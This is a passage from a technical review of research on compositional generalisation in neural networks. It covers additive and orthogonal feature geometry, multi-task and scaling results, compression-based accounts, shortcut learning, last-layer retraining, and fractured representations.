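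The best model passed 90% on at least one factor in every dataset, but no model was perfect throughout. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2, a later version of DINO, did best on properties such as shape, size and orientation. The features were therefore partly additive. In larger grids with two partners per value, some missing codes depend on long chains of trained ones (up to nine cells when n = 10), so small departures from additivity can add up along the chain.

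The researchers also trained small nonlinear classifiers on the fixed features, using more and more of the combinations. These are the accuracies on new combinations of the drawn shapes:

| Fixed features | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 55% | 65% | 75% | 82% |
| CLIP | 64% | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| DINO, large vision transformer | 70% | 83% | 91% | 95% |

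Every model improved as coverage increased, so pretraining did not replace varied combinations. At 93% coverage, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 80.1% on these shapes, not far below CLIP.

One possible reason is that web data also leave out many combinations. In LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, most of the noun-adjective pairs that researchers examined never occur. Rare or missing pairs include "tiny seat" and "melted apple". The real gap is somewhat smaller than this count suggests, because pairing nouns with adjectives also produces combinations few people would need, such as "electric cheese", and because captions can omit properties that are visible in the images.

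A grid can still be linked when many of its pairs are missing. The same researchers later used ImageNet-AO, a set of images each labelled with one adjective and one noun. They kept 80 adjectives and 80 nouns, which gives 6,400 possible pairs, but had only 3,243 images, so at least 49% of the pairs were missing. The equations for the vectors still had the maximum possible rank, 159 (2 × 80 − 1). The available pairs were therefore enough to determine a vector for every adjective and noun, provided that the code for each pair is the sum of its adjective and noun vectors.

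### Three requirements for a reliable classifier

So far, additive codes have been shown to be useful. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that they are also necessary. They take an encoder with fixed features and ask what those features must be like if a linear classifier, trained on only some combinations, is to work on all of them. They set three requirements:

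- *Divisibility*: the classifier can give every possible combination of answers.
- *Transferability*: after training on any permitted set of combinations, it is right on all the others.
- *Stability*: it assigns the same probabilities to the same input, whichever permitted set it trained on.

The theorem covers factors with two values each. With m factors, it holds under either of two rules for which training sets are permitted. The first permits every set of 2^(m−1) + 1 combinations, just over half the total. The second permits every set made up of one combination and the m others that differ from it in a single factor. Under either rule, the three requirements imply that the codes are sums of one vector per factor and that the factors are orthogonal, so the step from red to green is at right angles to the step from square to circle.

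With two colours and two shapes, both rules permit any three of the four combinations, and the theorem means the four codes must form a rectangle. The proof relies on Soudry and colleagues' result that gradient descent converges towards the maximum-margin boundary. This boundary crosses the shortest line between the two classes at its midpoint and at right angles.

When green circles are missing from the training set, green squares are the only green items, so their code must lie on the edge of the margin. Each of the four combinations is the only one of its colour in some training set. Stability requires the same boundary for every training set, so all four codes lie on the edge of the margin, and shape has no effect on the colour score. By the same reasoning, colour has no effect on the shape score.

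The shortest line from green squares to the red side must end exactly at red squares. If it ended partway towards red circles, it would change the shape score as well as the colour, and the same step in reverse from red squares would go beyond "square", where there are no codes. The step between green and red is the same for circles, so the codes are additive, and it leaves the shape score unchanged, so the factors are orthogonal.

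### What the theorem does not require

Stability does much of the work in this proof. To see how much, place red squares at (0, 0) and red circles at (4, 0), and try different positions for the green shapes. For each arrangement, train a maximum-margin classifier on every choice of three codes and test it on the fourth:

| Green squares | Green circles | Figure | Fourth code right? | Same boundaries each time? |
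|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | (4, 4) | rectangle | always | yes |
| (1, 4) | (5, 4) | slanted parallelogram | always | no |
| (3, 2) | (7, 2) | flatter parallelogram | not always | no |
| (0, 4) | (5, 5) | not a parallelogram | always | no |

In the third row, the codes are perfectly additive, but a classifier trained without green squares labels them red. The missing code can be calculated by adding and subtracting the other three, so the factors are recoverable even though ordinary training does not find them. Additive codes are therefore not enough for this kind of training unless the factors are also close to orthogonal. Uselis and colleagues prove that the two properties together are enough when each factor has two values.

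The last row is a problem for the claim of necessity because its codes are not additive, yet every answer is right whichever three combinations are used for training. Only the stability requirement rules it out. The researchers give larger examples in which linear classifiers separate every combination perfectly while R² is as low as 0.32. They describe exact stability as an idealisation, but argue that without it, boundaries can pass arbitrarily close to the codes and change completely after retraining. The theorem therefore proves that linear, orthogonal features are necessary for identical probabilities across training sets, a stronger requirement than correct answers on new combinations.

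The theorem also assumes that the encoder never changes and that gradient descent on the logistic loss runs to its limit, which it approaches very slowly. In practice, people train an encoder once, on a single dataset. If such an encoder handles a new combination correctly, the theorem does not imply that its features are linearly factored.

A separate result shows, without assuming stability or any particular training method, that features must have at least as many dimensions as there are factors, however many values each factor has. For example, three straight boundaries divide a plane into at most seven regions, which is too few to separate the eight combinations of three two-valued factors.

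### Tests of the predicted geometry

Uselis and colleagues looked for this geometry in many pretrained models, including CLIP and SigLIP, which both learn from images and captions, and three generations of DINO. The three main datasets each had four to seven factors, most with more than two values, so the tests go beyond what the theorem covers.

A linearity score can be high even when the features lack one factor, if another factor is strong. In an artificial example where the features contained no information about the second factor, R² was still 0.991. The researchers therefore rescaled the features so that every direction varied equally, which lowered the score to 0.564. They also kept only the directions that linear probes used to read the factors.

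On this stricter measure, the models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, while untrained baselines scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the dataset. A sum of separate factors thus accounted for about half the variation in the relevant features. The rest was spread over many directions, with no obvious structure.

Directions for different factors were also close to orthogonal. Their average cosine similarity was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for directions within the same factor. In an untrained network, the average between factors was 0.32. The contrast was much smaller for the adjectives and nouns in ImageNet-AO, where CLIP's similarity was 0.07 between the two groups, 0.10 among nouns and 0.14 among adjectives.

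Models with higher linearity classified new combinations more accurately. This relationship held even when the probes were trained on as little as 0.1% of the combinations, though it flattened when most models were close to perfect accuracy. It also held on ImageNet-AO and on computer-rendered animals when CLIP-like models used their own text features as classifiers, so it doesn't depend on training new probes.

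These results fit the theory, but they are correlations across models that also differ in size, data and training method. Some other cause could give a model both cleaner factors and higher accuracy. The comparison also measures accuracy rather than stability, the requirement the theorem relies on most. The strongest evidence that the data plays a causal role is still the 2025 experiment, in which the researchers changed the combinations directly.

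### Many tasks at once

Varied combinations may not be the only source of factored features. In a further experiment, Uselis and colleagues replaced the image network with a freely adjustable vector for each combination, and trained these vectors together with linear classifiers for all the factors. In most settings, R² reached at least 0.7, and the factors became more orthogonal as their number grew. No combinations were held out, so the experiment did not test generalisation. But it suggests that standard losses favour factored features when each item must be classified by several factors at once.

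Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025) prove a related result in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*. In their setup, each example is a hidden point whose D coordinates play the role of factors. The network receives a series of noisy measurements of the point, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function. It then answers several yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a randomly placed boundary the point is on. With two coordinates, the boundaries are straight lines.

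The proof is much like finding a position from several distances. Suppose the noise in the averaged measurements has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the best possible answer to one question is "yes" with a probability of 84%. The estimated point must then be about one standard deviation, or 0.1, on the "yes" side of the line that separates "yes" from "no". A second question with a line in another direction gives a second distance, and in two dimensions the two distances determine the estimate.

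Any system that gives the best possible probabilities must therefore contain an estimate of all the coordinates, if there are at least D questions and their boundaries point in enough different directions. With the usual S-shaped output function, a linear probe can recover the estimate almost exactly. The theorem guarantees orthogonal coordinates only when there are many more questions than coordinates.

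The argument requires noise. Without it, the correct probabilities are all 0 or 1, which shows which side of each line a point is on but not how far it is from the line. In the experiments, recurrent networks trained without noise did not form the same two-dimensional map of the points, and training with more noise improved how well the coordinates could be read in new regions.

To test this, Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks on points in a square, froze them, and fitted a linear probe to three quarters of the square. On the remaining quarter, the probe's median r² was 0.96, compared with 0.97 when it had examples from the whole square. Performance was poor when there were fewer questions than coordinates. Small transformers based on GPT-2 did well once there were as many questions as coordinates, and their coordinates were already close to orthogonal, while recurrent networks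 needed more questions. Individual units often responded to both coordinates, so the coordinates were separate directions in the network's activity rather than separate units.

*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026) extends the approach from continuous coordinates to categories such as colour names. It adds a layer in which units compete and the most active one wins, and finds that training on many tasks then recovers the categories themselves rather than a linear mixture of them.

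The questions have a different effect from the combinations in Uselis's grids. They make the network keep information about every factor, so it cannot rely on colour alone. But in Vafidis's test, the network had trained on points from all four quarters of the square, and only the probe was tested on a quarter missing from its training. The experiment therefore does not show whether more tasks can make up for combinations missing from the network's own training.

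## The view that larger models and more tasks are enough

When inputs have many factors, no training set can cover most of the combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, find that ordinary dense networks can handle unseen combinations if the network is large enough and the training data includes enough different combinations. They did not divide the networks into parts in advance or use a special training method.

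### Tasks built from modules

Each task in their main experiment is a small neural network that turns 16 numbers into 16 others. The researchers build these tasks from M *modules*, each a 16-by-16 table of random weights. A task uses up to K modules, each with a strength between 0.5 and 1:

output = Ω · ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + …)

Here x is the input, each Θ is a module's table, each z is its strength, and Ω is an output layer that all tasks share.

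A second network, the student, receives x and a description of the task, and must produce the same output. The student is a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of dense layers, usually four with 1,024 units each. It never receives the tables, so it has to learn what each module does from examples. The held-out tasks use new combinations of modules from training.

The modules interact because the ReLU comes after the addition. Suppose one module contributes 2 to a hidden unit and another contributes −3. Separately, they give outputs of 2 and 0, but together they give 0, since 2 − 3 is negative. A student that could only add a fixed contribution from each module would therefore fail.

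The number of possible selections grows quickly. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16, and 906,192 ways to choose six from 32.

### Holding out most of the tasks

Redhardt and colleagues held out between 12.5% and 99% of the tasks, and up to 99.9% in some experiments. Scores on the held-out tasks improved with more training tasks, whether the researchers added modules, combined more of them in each task or held out a smaller share.

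A student counted as successful if its R² on held-out tasks was above 0.95. The number of training tasks needed to reach this threshold grew more slowly than the total number of tasks in the family. For families of up to roughly 100,000 tasks, about 2,000 training tasks were enough.

They describe this growth as sub-exponential, but their evidence is narrower than the term suggests. Their definition concerns growth in K, the number of modules per task, whereas their plots fix K at 4, 5 or 6 and vary M. For a fixed K, even the total number of tasks grows only as a power of M.

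The definition is also stricter than the experiments, which test only the weight settings that training finds. It requires every setting that fits the training tasks to succeed on the held-out tasks too. A large enough network can't meet this requirement, because some of its settings fit all the training tasks but fail on a held-out one.

Larger students did better, given enough training tasks, even though a larger network has more room to memorise. In the experiment by Dasgupta and colleagues, larger networks relied more on stored examples, but that experiment had only four combinations, and training covered three of them.

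The main findings also held in a grid world where an agent had to satisfy new mixtures of preferences. Students chose the right action about 92% of the time when given a simple description of the task. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than multilayer perceptrons, so architecture still matters.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) likewise found that compositional reasoning improved steadily as transformers became wider and deeper, but analogical reasoning did not. Analogical reasoning almost never appeared at a width of 64, appeared more often at 128 and 256, and became harder to learn again at 512.

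### Finding modules that the description hides

The simplest description of a task lists the strength of every module. To find out whether students depended on such a convenient description, the researchers tried five others:

- The orthogonal version rotates the list, so that each number mixes several modules.
- The language version is an instruction such as "Use module A and module B".
- The invertible network scrambles the list nonlinearly without losing information.
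- The interval shuffle cuts the range of possible strengths into pieces and rearranges them.
- The few-shot version contains only examples of the task's inputs and outputs.

They then trained linear probes to recover the module strengths, first from the description and then from the student's third hidden layer. These are the R² scores with 16 modules and three per task:

| Description | Modules recovered from description | Modules recovered from third layer | Student's score on held-out tasks |
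|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Orthogonal | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Language | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Interval shuffle | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Few-shot | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the few-shot setting, a linear probe on the examples predicts the modules worse than always guessing the average, but a probe on the student's third layer recovers them well. By that layer, the student has converted the examples into a simpler encoding of which modules are in use. The third-layer probe was trained only on training tasks and tested on held-out ones, which is a harder test than the decodability measure of Uselis and colleagues, whose probe was trained on every combination.

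Students that failed on new tasks lost this information in their deeper layers, even when they received the plain list. Decodability and success rose and fell together across network sizes and shares of held-out tasks. Larger networks and more training tasks could improve both, so this correlation does not show that decodable modules cause success.

A theorem supports part of the connection. Suppose a student is right on more than 99% of cases, and any two tasks give the same answer on less than 80% of inputs. Some decoder can then identify the task from its description at least 90% of the time. But this decoder works on the description rather than the hidden layers, and it need not be linear. The finding that the modules can be linearly decoded from the hidden layers comes from experiments.

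Redhardt and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four image generators from 2023 and 2024: FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They used 27 kinds of prompt, such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt", and varied the animal, food and clothing. A vision-language model judged whether each picture contained all the right parts. The researchers also trained linear probes to recover these parts from the generator's activity, and tested the probes on combinations left out of their training. They took this activity from layers that do not simply receive a copy of the prompt.

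The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of prompt whose parts were easier to decode. Decodability accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the generator. The link could have another cause, because a picture of three animals doing different things may be harder both to draw and to decode. The results also don't measure how well the generators handle new combinations, because nobody controlled which combinations had appeared in their training data.

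### A compact solution exists

Redhardt and colleagues prove that a dense network of reasonable size can represent all the tasks without storing each one. To reach a maximum error of ε, a ReLU network needs at most on the order of 1/√ε + M units, where M is the number of modules. The required size therefore grows at most linearly with the number of modules, even though the number of tasks grows far faster.

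The difficulty is multiplication. The module strengths determine the task's weights, and the student then has to multiply these weights by the input. ReLU layers can only add numbers and cut off negative ones. The proof gets around this with the identity

ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4,

so the network only needs to compute squares. It can approximate the curve of a square with short straight lines, using one ReLU unit for each change of slope. With n equal pieces between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1/(4n²), so ten pieces bring it down to 0.0025.

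The first layer adds up the modules' tables to find the task's weights. The next layers multiply these weights by the input, and the remaining layers add up the products and apply the task's own ReLU and output layer.

Each table has 256 entries, so storing 32 modules takes 8,192 numbers, whereas storing a separate table for every selection of six modules would take about 232 million.

This comparison overstates the storage needed for memorising, because a network only has to memorise its training tasks. With 99% of the tasks held out, it would have to store 9,062 tables, or about 2.3 million numbers, which is still far more than the modules need. But if training included only 20 tasks, 20 tables would take less space than 32 modules.

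The theorem proves that a compact solution exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. Redhardt and colleagues leave this question open and suggest that the answer lies in neural networks' tendency to learn simple solutions.

### When composition is simpler than memorising

A preference for simple solutions can favour either side. Suppose there are n colours and n shapes, and each colour appears with k shapes in training. A network with separate features for colours and shapes has to store 2n entries, one for each value. A network with a detector for each training combination has to store nk:

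| Colours and shapes (n) | Shapes per colour (k) | Entries for separate features | Entries for combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 8 | 20 | 80 |

With one shape per colour, the detectors are simpler than separate features, and they are a shortcut because colour alone is enough to find the right entry. With two shapes per colour, the two solutions are equally simple, and with three or more, separate features are simpler. This would explain how the same bias can produce shortcuts in small grids and composable features in well-covered ones.

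The count is crude because it leaves out how hard each feature is to compute. It also implies that adding more values doesn't help when each value has two partners, but Uselis and colleagues generally found that it does.

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, develop the idea formally by defining compositionality as a kind of compression. They describe a network's internal codes with "sentences", which are short sequences of symbols, and a rule that turns each sentence into a code. The compositionality of a set of codes Z is

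C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W),

where K(Z) is the length of the shortest program that produces the codes, and K(Z|W) is the length that remains if the sentences W come for free. The ratio is high when the codes are complex but a short rule builds them from their parts.

For example, ten symbols can form 1,000 three-symbol sentences. If each sentence has an arbitrary code, the rule is a look-up table with 1,000 entries. The table needs only ten entries if each symbol has its own vector and the rule joins these vectors, or 100 if each pair of symbols has its own vector. In experiments on artificial codes, compositionality fell as each vector covered a longer run of symbols.

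A code that never changes also has a short rule, but it scores low because there is almost nothing to compress. A highly compositional code therefore has to express many different things. Elmoznino and colleagues define a property of codes but do not predict which codes training will produce. The shortest program cannot be computed in practice, so researchers can only estimate it.

The compression theory of Marty and colleagues does predict what training will find. A network should choose the rule with the lowest total of

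cost of the rule + N × extra cost per example,

where N is the number of training examples. The extra cost is the number of bits that the rule wastes on each label compared with the best possible prediction. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while the intended rule takes 600 bits and wastes none. The shortcut is cheaper overall until N reaches 500/0.5 = 1,000.

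Researchers estimated the complexity of a rule from how quickly a network learns it when no other cue is available. In one test, images of coloured digits carried small watermarks identifying their source. Knowing the source helped to predict the label, but a network had to memorise the watermarks to use them. The theory predicts that networks will switch from the digit's shape to the watermarks later when there are more watermarks to memorise. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. A network may therefore avoid memorising simply because there is too much to memorise.

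### More images or more combinations

This helps to resolve an apparent conflict with Uselis and colleagues, who found that four times as many images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. Redhardt and colleagues instead varied the number of different tasks. They generated new inputs throughout training, so each task had a practically unlimited supply of examples.

In Marty's formula, the number of images multiplies the error penalty per example. Separate features and stored combinations can both give perfect answers on the training combinations, so the penalty is zero for both, and adding images of those combinations leaves it at zero. New combinations lengthen the list of stored combinations, but separate features need no additions if all the values are already familiar.

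Other experiments fit this explanation. In one benchmark from *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), models trained only on final answers scored 0% on new combinations, no matter how many examples of each training combination they received.

Having more possible combinations can also improve generalisation, even when the share used in training stays the same. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained a simulated robot on a third of the possible commands. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, training covered 60 of 180 commands, and the robot carried out 85.1% of the others. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, training covered 16 of 48, and success on the others fell to 29%.

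This also explains how Redhardt's students could succeed with far lower coverage than Uselis's image networks. If training includes 1% of the ways to choose six modules from 32, each module appears in about 1,700 training tasks, but in a ten-by-ten grid with 80% coverage, each colour appears with only eight shapes. The students' problem was also easier in most cases, because the description identified the modules, while an image network has to find the factors in the pixels.

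An older result shows why more data is easily confused with more variety. In *\*-CFQ*, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of a fixed size to translate questions into database queries. Even with nearly 900,000 training examples, errors were about ten times as common when the combinations in training and test differed moderately as they were on a random split. But as the training sets grew, errors on new combinations kept falling after those on the random split had levelled off. The larger sets contained more distinct questions, so they probably also contained more combinations.

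A recent experiment with AI agents provides some evidence for the same view. *CompoWorld* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 1,000 recorded task attempts, either in single software environments or in several combined. Training on the combined environments raised its score on one benchmark, AutomationBench, from 12.83 to 33.33. Combining environments also made the tasks more complex, so variety may not be the only cause. The experiment also did not hold out particular combinations from training.

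Larger models may not help unless training also includes more combinations. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to apply sequences of transformations, such as rotating or moving, to objects on a grid. The networks did well on familiar sequences but consistently failed on new ones, and increasing the networks' size made little difference. These tasks may also be harder to compose than Redhardt's, because the order of the transformations matters, while Redhardt's modules can be added in any order.

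Better coverage doesn't always work either. When *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* raised coverage from 25% to 75% of the combinations of position and rotation, image generators' accuracy on rotation in held-out combinations rose from 5.6% to 100%. With combinations of shape and number, neither factor improved, and held-out accuracy at 75% coverage was 10.0% for shape and 46.4% for number. The generators often drew objects that touched, and the scoring program treated these as one object.

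### Training sets that defeat scaling

Redhardt and colleagues also tested different ways of choosing the training tasks, with 16 modules in total and three in each task. Every module has to appear in training, a condition called *compositional support*. Students generally failed on tasks with a module they had never encountered. Image generators similarly struggle with sizes outside their training range, and a network about 14 times larger did no better on these sizes (44.5% accuracy, compared with 51.5% for the smaller network).

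The training tasks also need *connected support*. This fails if the modules fall into two groups that never appear together, like the unlinked grid in which red and green occurred only with squares and circles. A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that tasks have one input and two hidden units, and the output is the sum of the two units. Modules A and B belong to one group, and C and D to the other:

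| Module | Weights in version 1 | Weights in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| D | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |

The two versions give identical outputs for A with B and for C with D, because it doesn't matter which hidden unit computes them. For A with C, the first version always gives 0 because the weights cancel out, while the second gives the absolute value of the input. If training never mixes the groups, no amount of data or computing power can show which version is correct.

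Schug and colleagues (2024) introduced the condition in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, where they proved that a learner can identify the modules, up to a linear transformation, without seeing an exponential number of combinations. Their proof covered students that build networks from modules in the same way as the teacher. Redhardt and colleagues point out that any student needs connected support, because the ambiguity is in the data. In their experiments, multilayer perceptrons did much worse when the training tasks were disconnected.

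When module frequencies were uneven, students did well if a few popular modules appeared in most tasks, but noticeably worse if a few modules were rare, even though the training set met both conditions. Most of the rare modules appeared in only one training task each. A network can easily memorise such a module's few appearances, so it can fit the training tasks without learning a reusable version. "Jump" in the SCAN test had a similar problem, since it appeared only as a single command.

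### The dispute over dense networks

Redhardt and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Jarvis and colleagues, who conclude from a linear theory that systematic generalisation requires a modular architecture. Part of the disagreement comes from how they define success. Jarvis and colleagues count any reliance on item-specific features as failure, while Redhardt and colleagues accept an R² above 0.95.

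If a network's only error on new items were to shrink its answers by the item-specific share from the linear examples, R² would be 1 − 0.27² = 0.93 with three features and above 0.9999 with ten, so a dense network can fail one test and pass the other almost perfectly.

The data also differ, in that Redhardt's student networks had no serial numbers to rely on and every output followed from the modules. Giving the networks a unique code for each training task, as well as its description, could test the linear theory. The theory suggests that they would come to rely on this code, but less so as the number of training tasks grew.

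Removing the serial numbers may not be enough, because nonlinear layers can create features for whole combinations, as in Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory. But that theory assumes the features are fixed. Redhardt's networks still improved as they grew, probably because training changed their features.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that gradient descent finds compositional structure only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. Outside this range, it reaches fractured solutions, and the researchers remove connections to recover a suitable structure. This conflicts with the idea that making a dense network larger is enough. But Redhardt and colleagues judged success by accuracy, and a fractured network might still give the right answers on new combinations.

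Redhardt and colleagues could test their claim only on artificial tasks, where they knew every module and controlled which ones appeared together. Researchers usually don't know the underlying factors in real data, so they can't check whether a larger dataset would meet the claim's conditions.

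## Is the composable feature missing, or present but unused?

A network that fails on red circles may have no shape feature that works for red objects, or it may have one that it doesn't use. If learning colour reduces the training signal for shape, the shape feature should stay weak, but in the theory of Jarvis and colleagues, the network learns the feature and mixes it with memorised items. The difference matters because an unused feature needs only new weights in the last layer, while a missing one has to be learned.

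### Retraining only the last layer

The best evidence that the feature is often present comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks in the ordinary way on data with a spurious correlation, then replaced only the last layer, training the new one on a small, balanced set of examples without the correlation. This layer can only take weighted sums of the features it receives, so if accuracy rises, the necessary information must already have been in those features.

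Their main example was Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The network has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, so only 240 of the 4,795 images show a mismatch. Researchers usually report *worst-group accuracy*, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the network handles worst. Kirichenko and colleagues varied how often the background matched, and also tested each network on birds against plain grey:

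| Background matches in training | Worst group, normal backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without mismatched images and did badly on them, but it recognised birds on grey backgrounds about as well as the network with balanced training. A picture's class scores were also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This is what one would expect if the two features are composable and the last layer gives the background too much weight.

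These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes many kinds of bird, so their bird features may have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on two-part pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and an image that was harder to classify below it. When the digit always matched the label in training, accuracy fell to 0% on pictures whose halves disagreed.

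Blacking out the digit is an unreliable way to test what such a network has learned about the lower half, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0 and the network may classify a blank space as a 1. The researchers instead trained a linear probe on the last convolutional layer, using balanced data. The probe recovered the lower half with high accuracy when that half showed another digit or an item of clothing, even though the network's own answers did not depend on it.

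The probe did much worse only on the hardest pairing, photographs of cars and trucks with a digit that always matched the class. It did well again when the digit was wrong in 1% of the training images. This fits the starvation account, in which a few exceptions keep the network learning the harder cue. Kirichenko and colleagues also note that Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found artificial datasets on which networks failed to represent some predictive features at all.

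On standard benchmarks, retraining the last layer did about as well as Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network and gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss:

| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
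| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell by about four points on both image tasks because the network stopped using a cue that was usually right. The networks for the two text tasks had also been pretrained on other data.

Follow-up work mostly supported the result. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Izmailov and colleagues (2022) found features from ordinary training highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as Group DRO. Qiu and colleagues (2023) removed the need for a balanced set by retraining the last layer on held-out examples, with more weight on those with a high loss.

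Retraining the last layer did much less to correct a preference for texture over shape. On pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The new last layer therefore achieved only about a fifth of the gain from training the whole network, and the rest required different features.

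### How much the deeper layers lose

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to the errors that a shortcut causes. They divided each network into six blocks, from the first convolutional layer to the final linear layer. They used a clean version of the data, in which the shortcut cue did not predict the label, and a skewed version, in which it almost always did. One cue was a handwritten digit, either faint or strong, in the corner of each photograph.

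Comparing a network trained on clean data with one trained on skewed data shows the total damage, but not where it occurs. The researchers therefore asked what would have happened if only some blocks had trained on the skewed data. Their method trains two networks in parallel:

1. Both networks start with the same weights.
2. At each step, one network trains on a batch of skewed images.
3. The second network copies the first one's early blocks. Its later blocks train on the clean versions of the same images.
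4. After training, both networks take a test on clean images.

If the second network still makes more errors than a fully clean one, its early blocks must be responsible. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this *forgetting* of the core feature. They also put later blocks trained on skewed data on top of clean early blocks. The drop in errors relative to a fully skewed network measures how far the early blocks normally *encode* the spurious cue. Training the networks in parallel lets the later blocks adapt gradually to the earlier ones, as they would in ordinary training.

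For a ResNet-18, a small image network, the strong corner digits raised the error on clean images from 4.3% to 25.3%. These are the shares of that increase as successive blocks are included:

| Block | Encoding the spurious cue | Forgetting the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 45.6% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 15.7% | 19.3% |
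| Final linear layer | 0.1% | 76.1% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the spurious cue and deep layers mostly forget the core feature. "Forgetting" is a misleading word for the final layer, because training that layer alone on clean data removes 76.1% of the damage, so the information was still available to it. Only the remaining quarter or so reflects a loss within the features. In this example, a clean final layer would reduce the error from 25.3% to about 9.4%, compared with 4.3% for a fully clean network.

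Across all three datasets and four kinds of network, the final layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting when the cue was almost always right. This is consistent with Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion that most of the core feature survives, but it also shows that some of it is lost. These networks had also been trained on ImageNet, so they already had useful features to lose.

The encoding column shows that training the final layer on skewed data caused almost no additional error when the features came from clean data. The final layer relies on the shortcut only after the earlier layers have made the spurious cue easy to use. Changing either the features or the final layer can therefore remove most of the damage, so neither can be singled out as the cause. No single block explained the whole effect.

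Networks encode different cues at different depths. In the celebrity photographs, where gender predicted hair colour, about 60% of the encoding took place in the block just before the final layer. "Early" therefore describes the encoding of the corner digits better than that of gender.

### The same picture from different networks

A feature that is present and used may still be badly built. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that conventional training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if separate mechanisms handle what should be one regularity, as when a network has one circle detector for green objects and another for blue ones. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation*.

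The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. An evolutionary algorithm produced variations of the chosen networks by changing their weights and adding units and connections. Such a network has so few possible inputs that one picture can show its entire behaviour, and researchers can also map each hidden unit's activity at every position.

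One of the bred pictures was a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote its network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed, then trained the same architecture from new random weights by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but the maps of the hidden units differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the maps are irregular patchworks, and the two sides match only in the final output.

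The researchers also changed one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that had no obvious meaning. The researchers selected the published examples to show each network at its best, and they also released the full set.

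The trained network might have tidy features spread across several units, which maps of single units would miss. Kumar and colleagues looked for such features with principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a layer's activity. They also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the bred one still produced meaningful variations.

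This is good evidence that two networks can have the same outputs but very different internal representations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes in causal terms how two representations can be equivalent on observed data but respond differently to an intervention.

The experiment does not show that the difference affects how networks handle new combinations, because each network draws a single image, its training covers the whole image, and there are no held-out combinations or misleading cues. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether a network trained on many skulls would learn symmetry once or become even more fractured. The comparison also favours the bred networks, because people kept choosing pictures whose variations looked interesting, and changing the weights tests for much the same property.

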